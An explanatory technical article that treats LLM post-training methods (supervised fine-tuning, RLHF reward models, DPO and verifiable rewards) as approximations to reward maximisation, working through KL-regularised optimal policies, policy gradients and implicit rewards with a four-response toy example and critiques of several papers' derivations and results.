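# Post-training as reward maximisation when the reward is unknown: supervised fine-tuning, reward models, DPO and verifiable rewards

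## The objective and the reward that is missing from it

Post-training is the stage in building a large language model that follows pretraining. During pretraining, a developer adjusts a neural network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, most of it from the internet. The resulting network can continue almost any document, but it makes a poor assistant. According to the RLHF Book, an online textbook, it may respond to "What is the capital of France?" with more questions of the same kind. Post-training turns the network into a system that answers.

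Developers post-train language models in four main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model to reproduce example answers, called demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they ask people which of two answers is better, train a second network (the reward model) to predict those preferences, and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model to the same kind of preferences without a reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, for instance by running tests on code, and its score serves as the reward.

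Researchers often present supervised fine-tuning, reward models, DPO and verifiable rewards as versions of one problem, which is to find the model whose answers earn the highest expected reward. This works reasonably well as mathematics, but it leaves out the hardest part of the developer's task, because the reward that people care about does not exist in any form a computer could use. Training always maximises a substitute, and the four methods differ mostly in where the substitute comes from.

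### A language model as a policy

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these along a response $y$ of $T$ tokens gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\,\times\,\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\,\times\,\cdots\,\times\,\pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1}).$$

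Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training changes. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from rewards, a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the term token by token, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. In the standard RLHF set-up, as the RLHF Book describes it, the complete response is a single action that earns one score and ends the episode. This coarser reading is enough for most of what follows, and under it a policy is a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Since probabilities add up to one, training can make a response more likely only by making others less likely.

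The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward $r$ of the policy's own responses to prompts from some collection $\mathcal D$. The second is a charge for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model from which training starts, which has usually been through SFT already. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

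$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as $\pi$ puts probability on responses that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ would hardly ever produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point.

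The objective penalises the policy for moving away from its starting model, largely because its users do not fully trust the reward $r$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, explains that a reward model is accurate only near the kind of responses it has seen, and that without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Sharma's lecture slides, *The Post-Training Frontier*, say simply that learned rewards are imperfect. If the reward were perfect, the remaining argument for the penalty would be that it keeps responses varied.

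### Utility and reward

Let $u(x,y)$ be the utility of a response, meaning how good it is by the standard people intend, while $r(x,y)$ is the number that training uses. A developer wants a policy with high expected $u$, but the formula above uses $r$ because $u$ is unknown.

A formula for $u$ is hard to write partly because people can recognise a good answer without being able to define one. The formula would have to take any string of tokens and return how accurate, useful and well judged it is as a reply to a particular prompt from a particular person. The RLHF Book refers to the "often inexpressible nature of an individual's preferences" and calls the reward in RLHF "at best a proxy objective".

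Asking people to score responses directly does not solve this problem. Sharma gives the example of a one-line summary of a news report about a small earthquake, where the summary exaggerates the damage. Raters have no common scale for deciding whether it deserves 3.2, 4.1 or 6.6, and their scores are noisy. This is one reason developers usually ask people to compare two responses instead. People can do this more reliably, but a comparison gives less information because it shows which response is better and not by how much.

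A developer also cannot get $u$ from the pretrained model's probabilities, which reflect how often people write something, not whether it is correct. Rafailov and colleagues observe that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people believe, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers on the topic.

Even in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a final answer with a key, the comparison measures only part of the utility, because it leaves out whether the reader could follow the working. A single function $u$ is also an idealisation, since people disagree about what a good answer is. This idealisation is common. Rafailov and colleagues, for example, assume that human judgements come from a latent reward "which we do not have access to", and derive their method from that assumption.

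In an invented example we can stipulate the utilities, which no developer can do in practice. Suppose a model can give only four responses to a maths question. Response A is correct and explained ($u = 2$), B is correct without working ($u = 1$), C is wrong ($u = 0$), and D is wrong but flatters the person who asked ($u = -1$). The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.20, 0.30, 0.49 and 0.01. It answers wrongly half the time, though it rarely flatters, and its expected utility is 0.20 × 2 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.49 × 0 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.69.

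### The best policy for a given reward

For any reward and any $\beta > 0$ the objective has an exact solution. The result is older than its use in language models, and the proof is short; *Agentic Monte Carlo* is one recent work that goes through it. Fix a prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. Written as a single sum, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

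Now define a candidate policy, which takes the reference policy and multiplies each probability by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big).$$

$Z$, the partition function, is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)) + \beta\log Z$. Put this in place of $r(y)$ in the sum, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancels:

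$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on the policy, so maximising $J$ means minimising the KL divergence from $\pi^*$. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$. Hence $\pi^*$ is the unique optimal policy, and $J(\pi^*) = \beta\log Z$.

With $\beta = 1$ and the true utility in the place of the reward, the example comes out as follows.

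| Response | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | $u$ | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \times \exp(u)$ | $\pi^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct and explained | 0.20 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.530 |
| B, correct without working | 0.30 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.293 |
| C, wrong | 0.49 | 0 | 0.490 | 0.176 |
| D, wrong but flattering | 0.01 | −1 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | $Z$ = 2.787 | 1.000 |

Expected utility rises from 0.69 to 1.35. Subtracting the divergence penalty of 0.33 leaves an objective value of 1.02, which equals the logarithm of 2.787.

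Even with a perfect reward, the best policy at this $\beta$ still answers wrongly more than one time in six, because C started with almost half of the probability and the penalty discourages removing it. At $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.80, and expected utility rises to 1.77. At $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of A is more than 99.9 per cent. Lowering $\beta$ can only raise expected utility when $r$ equals $u$, but this is not guaranteed when $r$ is a substitute for $u$.

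The formula also shows that the solution only reweights the reference policy's responses, so a response with probability zero under the reference policy has probability zero under $\pi^*$, however high its reward. The absolute level of the reward does not matter either. Adding 10 to all four utilities multiplies every entry in the fourth column and $Z$ by the same factor, so $\pi^*$ does not change. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt have the same optimal policy.

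*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference policy as a prior belief about what to write, the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ as evidence, and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. Under this interpretation, an error in the reward acts like false evidence, and a larger $\beta$ gives less weight to all evidence, true or false.

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ has a closed form, but training is still necessary, partly because $Z$ is impractical to compute. In the example $Z$ has four terms, but for a real model it is a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ responses of exactly 100 tokens, and each prompt needs its own sum. One could estimate $Z$ by averaging $\exp(r/\beta)$ over samples from the reference policy, but the exponential allows one rare, high-scoring response to dominate the average, and an estimate from a sample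 that misses it will be far off. Rafailov and colleagues accordingly describe estimating $Z$ as computationally demanding. Even if $Z$ were known, $\pi^*$ only reweights finished texts, and a developer needs a network that produces them from left to right.

### Climbing towards it: the policy gradient

Developers therefore approach $\pi^*$ in small steps, by gradient ascent: find the direction in which a tiny change of the parameters $\theta$ would raise the objective most, move a little that way, and repeat. Expected reward is awkward to differentiate, because $\theta$ affects it only by changing which responses come up. Sharma gives the usual way out, the log-derivative trick. Leave the penalty aside for a moment. Expected reward is the sum of $r(y)\,\pi_\theta(y)$ over all responses, and only $\pi_\theta$ depends on $\theta$, so its gradient is the sum of $r(y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y)$. By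 the chain rule $\nabla\pi_\theta(y)$ equals $\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$. Substituting this gives

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, and sampling can estimate an average. Nobody has to differentiate $r$, which may be a person's score, a network or the output of a compiler. One round of training then goes like this:

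1. Sample responses to a batch of prompts from the current policy.
2. Score each response with $r$.
3. For each response, compute $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$, the direction in which to move the parameters so as to make that response more likely.
4. Multiply each direction by its score, average, and move $\theta$ a small step along the result.
5. Go back to the first step with the new policy.

Raw scores make poor weights because their overall level affects the updates. If every utility in the example were 10 points higher, each sampled response would get a strong push upwards, including the wrong ones, and the better responses would pull ahead only after many samples. The remedy is to subtract a baseline from each score, which gives the response's advantage. A baseline that is the same for all responses to a prompt leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ averages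 to zero over the policy's own responses, and it can make the gradient estimate far less noisy. According to *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026), the best baseline under suitable conditions is the expected reward for that prompt. PPO, the usual algorithm in RLHF, estimates the baseline with an extra network, while GRPO, a common choice in RLVR, uses the average score of several responses to the same prompt. Both still maximise the same expected reward, as the survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) stresses.

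In the example the baseline is 0.69, and the advantages of A, B, C and D are +1.31, +0.31, −0.69 and −1.69. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number for each response (its logit, which a softmax turns into a probability). The gradient for each logit is then the response's probability times its advantage, which gives +0.262, +0.093, −0.338 and −0.017. One exact step of size 1 takes the policy to about (0.274, 0.347, 0.368, 0.010), with an expected utility of 0.88. D, the worst response, becomes slightly more likely, rising from 0.0100 to 0.0104. Training on a model's own samples corrects the mistakes that the samples contain, and D is sampled so rarely that its gradient is close to zero, so it gains a little of the probability that C loses.

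The KL penalty changes only the weight, which becomes $r(y) - \beta\log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$. When training starts, the logarithm is zero, so the penalty has no effect. At $\pi^*$, every response has the same weight, $\beta\log Z = 1.02$. Subtracting the baseline makes all four advantages zero, so the policy stops changing.

### Four methods as one gradient

Like reinforcement learning, SFT and DPO have gradients made of $\nabla\log\pi$ terms, each multiplied by a weight. SFT raises the log-probability of demonstrations, so each demonstration has a weight of 1. DPO puts a positive weight on the preferred response of a pair and a negative weight of equal size on the rejected one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the technical report that introduced GRPO, writes SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO in this form and distinguishes them by the source of the responses, the source of the reward, and the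 rule that turns the reward into a weight. In the table, $\hat r(y) = \beta\log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ is the implicit reward of a policy, which is, up to a constant for each prompt, the reward for which that policy would be optimal.

| Method | Where the responses come from | Weight on $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ | Who supplied the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A stored set of demonstrations | 1 | Whoever wrote or selected the demonstrations |
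| RLHF | The current policy | Reward model's score, minus the KL term, minus a baseline | People who compared responses, by way of the reward model |
| DPO | A stored set of response pairs | $+\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_{\text{rejected}} - \hat r_{\text{preferred}})$ on the preferred response, the same with a minus sign on the rejected one | People who compared those pairs |
| RLVR | The current policy | Verifier's score, minus the average for the prompt, often rescaled | Whoever wrote the program and its answer key or tests |

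Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, carry the idea furthest for SFT and reinforcement learning, but they leave out DPO. They start from a common objective, the expected reward minus $\mu$ times the KL divergence from the demonstrations to the policy. Its gradient is the policy gradient on the model's own responses plus $\mu$ times the plain SFT gradient on the demonstrations. They then write the gradient of each algorithm in their table as a product of four factors: a mask that switches off unsafe updates, a denominator, an advantage and the gradient of the probability. They conclude that SFT and reinforcement learning do not conflict and can share one loss.

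The paper's objective and notation differ from the standard ones. Its penalty measures distance from the demonstrations, not from the starting model, and takes the divergence in the opposite direction. Its $\pi_{ref}$ is the denominator of the estimator, which for PPO is the policy that generated the samples and for SFT is the current policy. The paper's claim that all these estimators point towards improvement also depends on assumptions about the data. For SFT, it assumes that the demonstrations come from an expert policy, but their weight is still 1 if they come from a mediocre one.

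The common form is a useful guide to what a developer can vary. *DeepSeekMath* includes an experiment that changes only one column of the table, the source of the responses, and keeps the weighting rule the same. The researchers trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters on sampled solutions to maths problems, with a weight of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In one run the solutions came from the frozen SFT model, and in the other they came from the current version of the model being trained. The two runs did about equally well early on, but the second was later clearly ahead on both benchmarks. *DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO, which also makes poor responses less likely and scales its weights by score, did better still.

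Similar gradients, however, need not carry similar information about $u$. In the running example, DPO and RLVR can give A the same weight for different reasons. If DPO starts from the reference policy at $\beta = 1$ with a pair in which somebody preferred A to C, the implicit rewards are all zero, $\sigma(0)$ is one half, and A gets a weight of +0.5. If RLVR uses a program that gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the average score is 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.5, so A again gets +0.5 before any rescaling. The DPO weight reflects a person's reading of two whole responses, while the RLVR weight reflects only a match with an answer key. B therefore also gets +0.5 under RLVR, and the explanation in A counts for nothing. A person who compared A with B could have taken the explanation into account. But the same person might also have been swayed by D's flattery and preferred it to C, in which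 case DPO would have given D +0.5, a mistake that the program cannot make.

Zhao and colleagues make a related criticism of the wider literature, that comparing objectives by their form overlooks which behaviours a method can introduce and which failures it can detect. Focusing on form also makes it easy to forget that someone supplied the judgement. RLVR removes the annotators, but someone still decided that passing the tests or matching the answer key makes an answer good. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) therefore overstate the difference when they write, in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*, that RLVR eliminates the subjectivity of RLHF.

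None of the four weights allows for the judgement being wrong. *DeepSeekMath* notes that all current methods fully trust the reward signal, and that about 20 per cent of the labels in PRM800K, a carefully annotated set of step-by-step maths solutions, are incorrect. The KL penalty does not solve this problem, because it penalises distance from the reference model equally whether the move is towards a good response or a bad one.

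The main experiment by Lv and colleagues can be read the same way. Their hybrid method samples eight solutions to each maths question. It takes a reinforcement learning step if any of them is correct, and an SFT step on a stored solution if all eight fail. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 52.7 on six maths benchmarks, against 46.5 for SFT followed by GRPO, 44.5 for SFT alone and 43.1 for GRPO alone. The paper attributes this gain to treating the two signals as one, but at least part of it has a simpler explanation. When all eight attempts fail, the verifier gives each a reward of zero, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes no policy gradient. The stored solution then supplies a correct answer, which the verifier could have marked as correct but could not have produced.

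## Fitting demonstrations: supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest of the four methods. Its basic form involves no score, but researchers have derived a reward from it in several ways, and their derivations have led to different advice about learning rates, penalties and how to weight examples.

### The procedure

People can write demonstrations by hand, but this is slow and costly. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that carry out research tasks, describes two automatic alternatives, taking successful responses from a stronger model and fine-tuning a model repeatedly on its own output. Developers normally filter the responses before training on them. For *Harness-Search* (2026), a multi-agent search system, researchers recorded GPT-5.5 in three roles, discarded malformed responses and failed tool calls, and kept 1,132 examples from 181 queries. The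 filter did not use the reference answers, so a well-formed response could pass even if the search ended in a wrong answer.

The developer then minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x, y^*_{<t})\Big],$$

where $y^*$ is a demonstration. The model predicts each token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens, never from its own. If $p_{\text{demo}}$ is the distribution of demonstrations, the loss equals $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{demo}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ plus a constant, so it is lowest when the policy gives each response exactly as often as the demonstrators do.

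The remaining choices are the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and the number of passes through the data. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives $2\times10^{-5}$ as the usual learning rate for SFT, forty times the usual rate for DPO. *Harness-Search* also uses $2\times10^{-5}$, reaching it gradually over the first tenth of training. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) made one pass over maths solutions at $5\times10^{-5}$ and three over medical questions at $2\times10^{-5}$.

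These settings matter because the SFT loss contains no KL penalty. As *Agent Q* (2024) points out, only the limit on training rounds keeps the policy near its starting point. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains models to operate computers, adds new demonstrations in every round but restarts each round from the same base checkpoint so that drift does not build up.

In the running example, suppose that 70 per cent of the demonstrations are A (correct and explained) and 30 per cent are B (correct without working). Trained to convergence, the SFT policy gives A and B in those proportions and never gives C or D. Its expected utility is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.70, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.7 × log(0.70/0.20) + 0.3 × log(0.30/0.30) = 0.88. At $\beta = 1$ the objective is 0.82, against 1.02 for the optimal policy. The SFT policy has higher expected utility than the optimal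 policy (1.70 against 1.35), but its larger KL penalty outweighs that gain. A developer who trusts the demonstrators may reasonably prefer the SFT policy.

### The reward that demonstrations imply

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from somebody's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. In the maximum-entropy version, which *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) applies to language models, the learner assumes that the expert acts well but with some randomness. With a reference policy added, the assumption is that demonstrations come from a policy of the form derived earlier, $\pi_r(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)/Z_r$. The learner then chooses the reward $r$ that makes the demonstrations most likely:

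$$\max_r\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta - \log Z_r\big].$$

The expression in brackets is $\log\pi_r(y)$, so this is the SFT objective written in terms of a reward. Conversely, any policy that gives positive probability to the same responses as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ has the required form, with its implicit reward as $r$, so SFT also fits a reward.

The equivalence is exact, but every such policy is optimal for some reward, so the result does not restrict what SFT can learn or show that the implicit reward resembles the utility. The demonstrations also determine only the ratio $r/\beta$, up to a constant for each prompt. An expert with preferences twice as strong would behave identically if $\beta$ were also twice as large.

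The table compares the implicit reward with the true utility at $\beta = 1$. The one-step column uses the set-up from the earlier policy-gradient example, with one logit per response and a single exact step of size 1.

| Response | Share of demonstrations | Utility | Implicit reward at convergence | Implicit reward after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct and explained | 0.70 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
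| B, correct without working | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| C, wrong | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −0.43 |
| D, wrong but flattering | 0 | −1 | −∞ | 0.05 |

B's implicit reward is zero because the demonstrators give B exactly as often as the reference policy does, which has little to do with how good B is. At convergence, C and D both have an implicit reward of minus infinity, so it doesn't distinguish a plain mistake from a flattering one. Real training stops before convergence, when the implicit reward can rank them wrongly. After one step, D's implicit reward is almost equal to B's and well above C's, although D is the worst response. This happens because the SFT gradient lowers the logit of an undemonstrated response in proportion to its current probability, and D starts with a probability of only 0.01.

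In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that SFT is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a related method that works token by token, and extract the implicit reward for every token from the finished SFT model. They train the policy further on this reward and report consistent gains over the original SFT models on instruction-following benchmarks. It is not entirely clear from the theory where these gains come from. If the reward were $\beta\log(\pi_{\text{SFT}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and the penalty kept the same $\beta$, the optimal policy would be the SFT model itself, so any improvement must come from something else, such as a different baseline or a weaker penalty.

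A weaker penalty exaggerates the differences between the demonstrators and the reference policy, which can include the demonstrators' faults. Suppose the demonstrations were 65 per cent A, 30 per cent B and 5 per cent D. D would then be five times as common as under the reference policy, and A only 3.25 times as common, so D would have the highest implicit reward. Training on that reward with $\beta$ halved would raise D's probability from 5 to about 9 per cent.

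A developer can also build a reward from demonstrations more directly, by scoring the model's own samples on similarity to the demonstrated answer. This gives partial credit to a good paraphrase, but less than full credit to a response better than the demonstration.

### Wang and colleagues' derivation

Wang and colleagues reach the implicit reward by a longer route. They begin with the problem of matching the demonstrators while staying near the reference policy:

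$$\min_\pi\; D_f(\pi\,\|\,p_{\text{demo}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

(Their version compares distributions over states and tokens; treating a whole response as one action gives the simpler form here.) $D_f$ is an f-divergence, one of a family of measures of difference between distributions, each generated by a convex function $f$. Every such function has a convex conjugate, $f^*(t) = \max_u\{ut - f(u)\}$, and the conjugate allows them to rewrite the divergence as a maximisation over an arbitrary function, which they call $-r$. After they exchange the order of the minimum and the maximum, the problem becomes

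$$\max_r\; \Big\{-\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{demo}}}\big[f^*(-r)\big] - \max_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big\}.$$

The inner problem maximises the standard objective, and its maximum is $\beta\log Z_r$. For $f$, the paper uses total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and takes its conjugate to be the identity, $f^*(t) = t$. This leaves $\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{demo}}}[r] - \beta\log Z_r$, and maximising it is the same as maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations.

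Wang and colleagues' proof fails because of its choice of conjugate. The table of conjugates in *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) gives the identity function for total variation only where $t$ lies between −1/2 and 1/2. The reward must stay within the same limits, but the proof places no limits on it. In the running example, the SFT policy needs rewards from 1.25 down to minus infinity, and no shift by a constant can fit that range into an interval of length 1.

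This changes which policy is optimal. At $\beta = 1$, the reference policy scores 0.50 on the original matching problem, all of it from total variation, because its KL penalty is zero. The SFT policy matches the demonstrations perfectly but scores 0.88 because of its KL penalty. Lower scores are better, so SFT is worse than no training by Wang and colleagues' starting criterion. The true minimum is 0.42, at a policy that gives A 36 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent, C 33 per cent and D less than 1 per cent. The derivation works if the demonstrations cover every response that the reference policy can give and $\beta$ is small enough for the implicit rewards to span no more than 1. Their broader conclusion, that SFT fits an implicit reward, still holds because the likelihood argument establishes it without total variation.

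Wang and colleagues also observe that $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ enters the final SFT objective only as a constant, so it does not restrain the updates. To compensate, they propose smaller steps. They cut the SFT learning rate from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ for Llama-3-8B and to $1\times10^{-6}$ for Mistral-7B, then applied DPO with its settings unchanged. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark of instruction following, Mistral's length-controlled win rate after DPO was 21.5 per cent, against 15.6 per cent with the usual SFT rate. The paper describes this as a relative gain of 25 per cent, though the two figures give 38. Before DPO, Mistral's improvement was much smaller, from 5.7 to 6.7 per cent. Llama's win rate after DPO rose from 17.3 to 19.4 per cent.

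The result is a good reason to try a lower learning rate when DPO will follow, but it is only weak evidence for the theory, because many accounts of overfitting would predict the same benefit. Wang and colleagues also used public checkpoints as baselines without retraining them, so the learning rate may not have been the only difference. Zhu and colleagues tried a more direct remedy, adding a KL penalty to ordinary SFT. With 10,000 examples, the average accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B on three medical benchmarks fell from 33.4 to 31.0 per cent, while that of Qwen2.5-7B on five maths benchmarks hardly changed. They did not follow these runs with DPO, but their results make it hard to treat the missing penalty as a general defect.

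### Filtered samples and a lower bound

When the demonstrations are samples that passed a filter, SFT has a more direct connection with expected reward. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, present SFT as maximising a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective, and Zhu and colleagues build on their argument. Let $\mu$ be the policy that generated the samples, and let $R(y)$ be 1 if a response passes the filter and 0 if it fails. Provided that $\mu$ can produce every passing response that $\pi$ can, the expected reward of $\pi$ is an average over samples from $\mu$, each weighted by the ratio of the two probabilities. For any positive number $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$, with equality only at $u = 1$. Taking $u = \pi(y)/\mu(y)$ gives

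$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}R(y)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[R(y)\left(1+\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right)\right].$$

Only $\log\pi(y)$ on the right-hand side depends on the policy being trained, and $R(y)$ removes the samples that failed. Maximising that side is therefore SFT on the filtered samples. Zhu and colleagues state the bound without the constants, which makes it trivially true, because the log-probability of a response is never positive and the expected reward is never negative.

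Suppose a developer samples from the reference policy in the example and keeps the correct answers, A and B. Before training, $\pi$ equals $\mu$, and the expected reward and the bound are both 0.50. SFT to convergence gives a policy that produces 40 per cent A and 60 per cent B, the same proportions as in the kept samples. Its expected reward is 1, but its bound is only 0.85. A policy that produces 90 per cent A and 10 per cent B would also have an expected reward of 1, and a higher utility, but its bound is 0.47, lower than before training. The bound becomes looser as the policy moves away from its data, and it falls steeply when the policy gives very little probability to a response that the data contain.

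*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), which proposes a way to learn from negative examples too, reaches the same practical conclusion. Training without negative examples tends to keep the policy close to the one that generated its data, so progress soon requires new samples. Qin and Springenberg's alternative, iw-SFT, tightens the bound by multiplying the loss by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the reference policy's. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tests a version that restricts this ratio to between 0.2 and 1.8.

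The lower bound is a sound reason to expect SFT on filtered samples to raise the pass rate. It applies less directly to answers written by people, because their $\mu$ is unknown. The reward it bounds is the filter's output, which is the same for A and B in the example.

### Is the weight 1/π a defect?

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the SFT gradient as if the responses came from the model. For a single demonstration $y^*$,

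$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf 1[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\right].$$

The SFT gradient is a policy gradient in which the reward is 1 for an exact copy of the demonstration and 0 for anything else, multiplied by a weight of $1/\pi_\theta(y)$. Wu and colleagues argue that this weight becomes too large when the model assigns the demonstration a low probability, which makes training unstable and causes overfitting to rare examples. *GFT* (2026) gives the same derivation and calls SFT a degenerate form of reinforcement learning with a very sparse reward and high variance.

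The argument fails as an account of exploding gradients, because the factor $1/\pi_\theta(y^*)$ exactly cancels the probability of sampling $y^*$. Estimating the right-hand side by sampling would give enormous variance, since the model would almost never produce an exact copy of $y^*$. SFT takes $y^*$ from the dataset, so it avoids this sampling variance. For a target token with probability $p$, the gradient on that token's logit is $1-p$, which cannot exceed 1.

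Wu and colleagues' correction, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), nevertheless changes the objective. It multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability $p$ and treats that factor as a constant when differentiating, which their appendix shows is equivalent to maximising $\pi$ instead of $\log\pi$. The gradient with respect to the token's logit changes from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$. It drops from 0.99 to about 0.01 for a token with probability 0.01, and stays at about 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99. The model therefore learns most from tokens to which it already assigns a moderate probability, and almost nothing from very unlikely ones. An unlikely token may be an error in the data, an unusual turn of phrase, or a fact that the model has not learned.

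The results fit this description. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked maths solutions and measured their average accuracy on five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.9 per cent to 18.0 with SFT and 31.6 with DFT. LLaMA-3.1-8B rose from 1.0 per cent to 6.3 with SFT and 11.0 with DFT. On factual questions from Natural Questions, however, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2 per cent to 36.6, whereas DFT lowered it to 30.1.

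One of the paper's experiments also counts against the reinforcement learning explanation. The derivation concerns whole responses, and weighting whole responses by their probability removes $1/\pi$ exactly. But this weighting scored 15.8 per cent on the maths benchmarks, no better than the untrained 1.5B model. Only token-level weighting produced the large gain, so the benefit probably comes from discounting surprising tokens and not from repairing a policy gradient. In the running example, a model does best under whole-response weighting by always giving the most common demonstration. With 70 per cent A, this happens to be the best answer. With the filtered data from the previous subsection, 40 per cent A and 60 per cent B, the model would always give B, for a utility of 1.0 against 1.4 with SFT.

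Other researchers have had mixed results with DFT. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, which proposes a rival method, reports that DFT scored below the base model on TruthfulQA (54.5 against 66.1) and far below it on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions (47.3 against 73.9). Zhu and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which DFT gives more weight to demonstrations that are already likely and training makes these likelier still, so the model learns from a shrinking part of the data while drifting away from the base model. Their remedy, Anchored SFT, adds a small penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ to the DFT loss.

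| Method | Medical, 10,000 examples | Medical, 100,000 examples | Maths, 10,000 examples | Maths, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.4 | 31.4 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| SFT | 33.4 | 35.7 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 38.1 | 27.8 | 26.0 |
| Anchored SFT | 42.0 | 40.0 | 28.8 | 30.5 |

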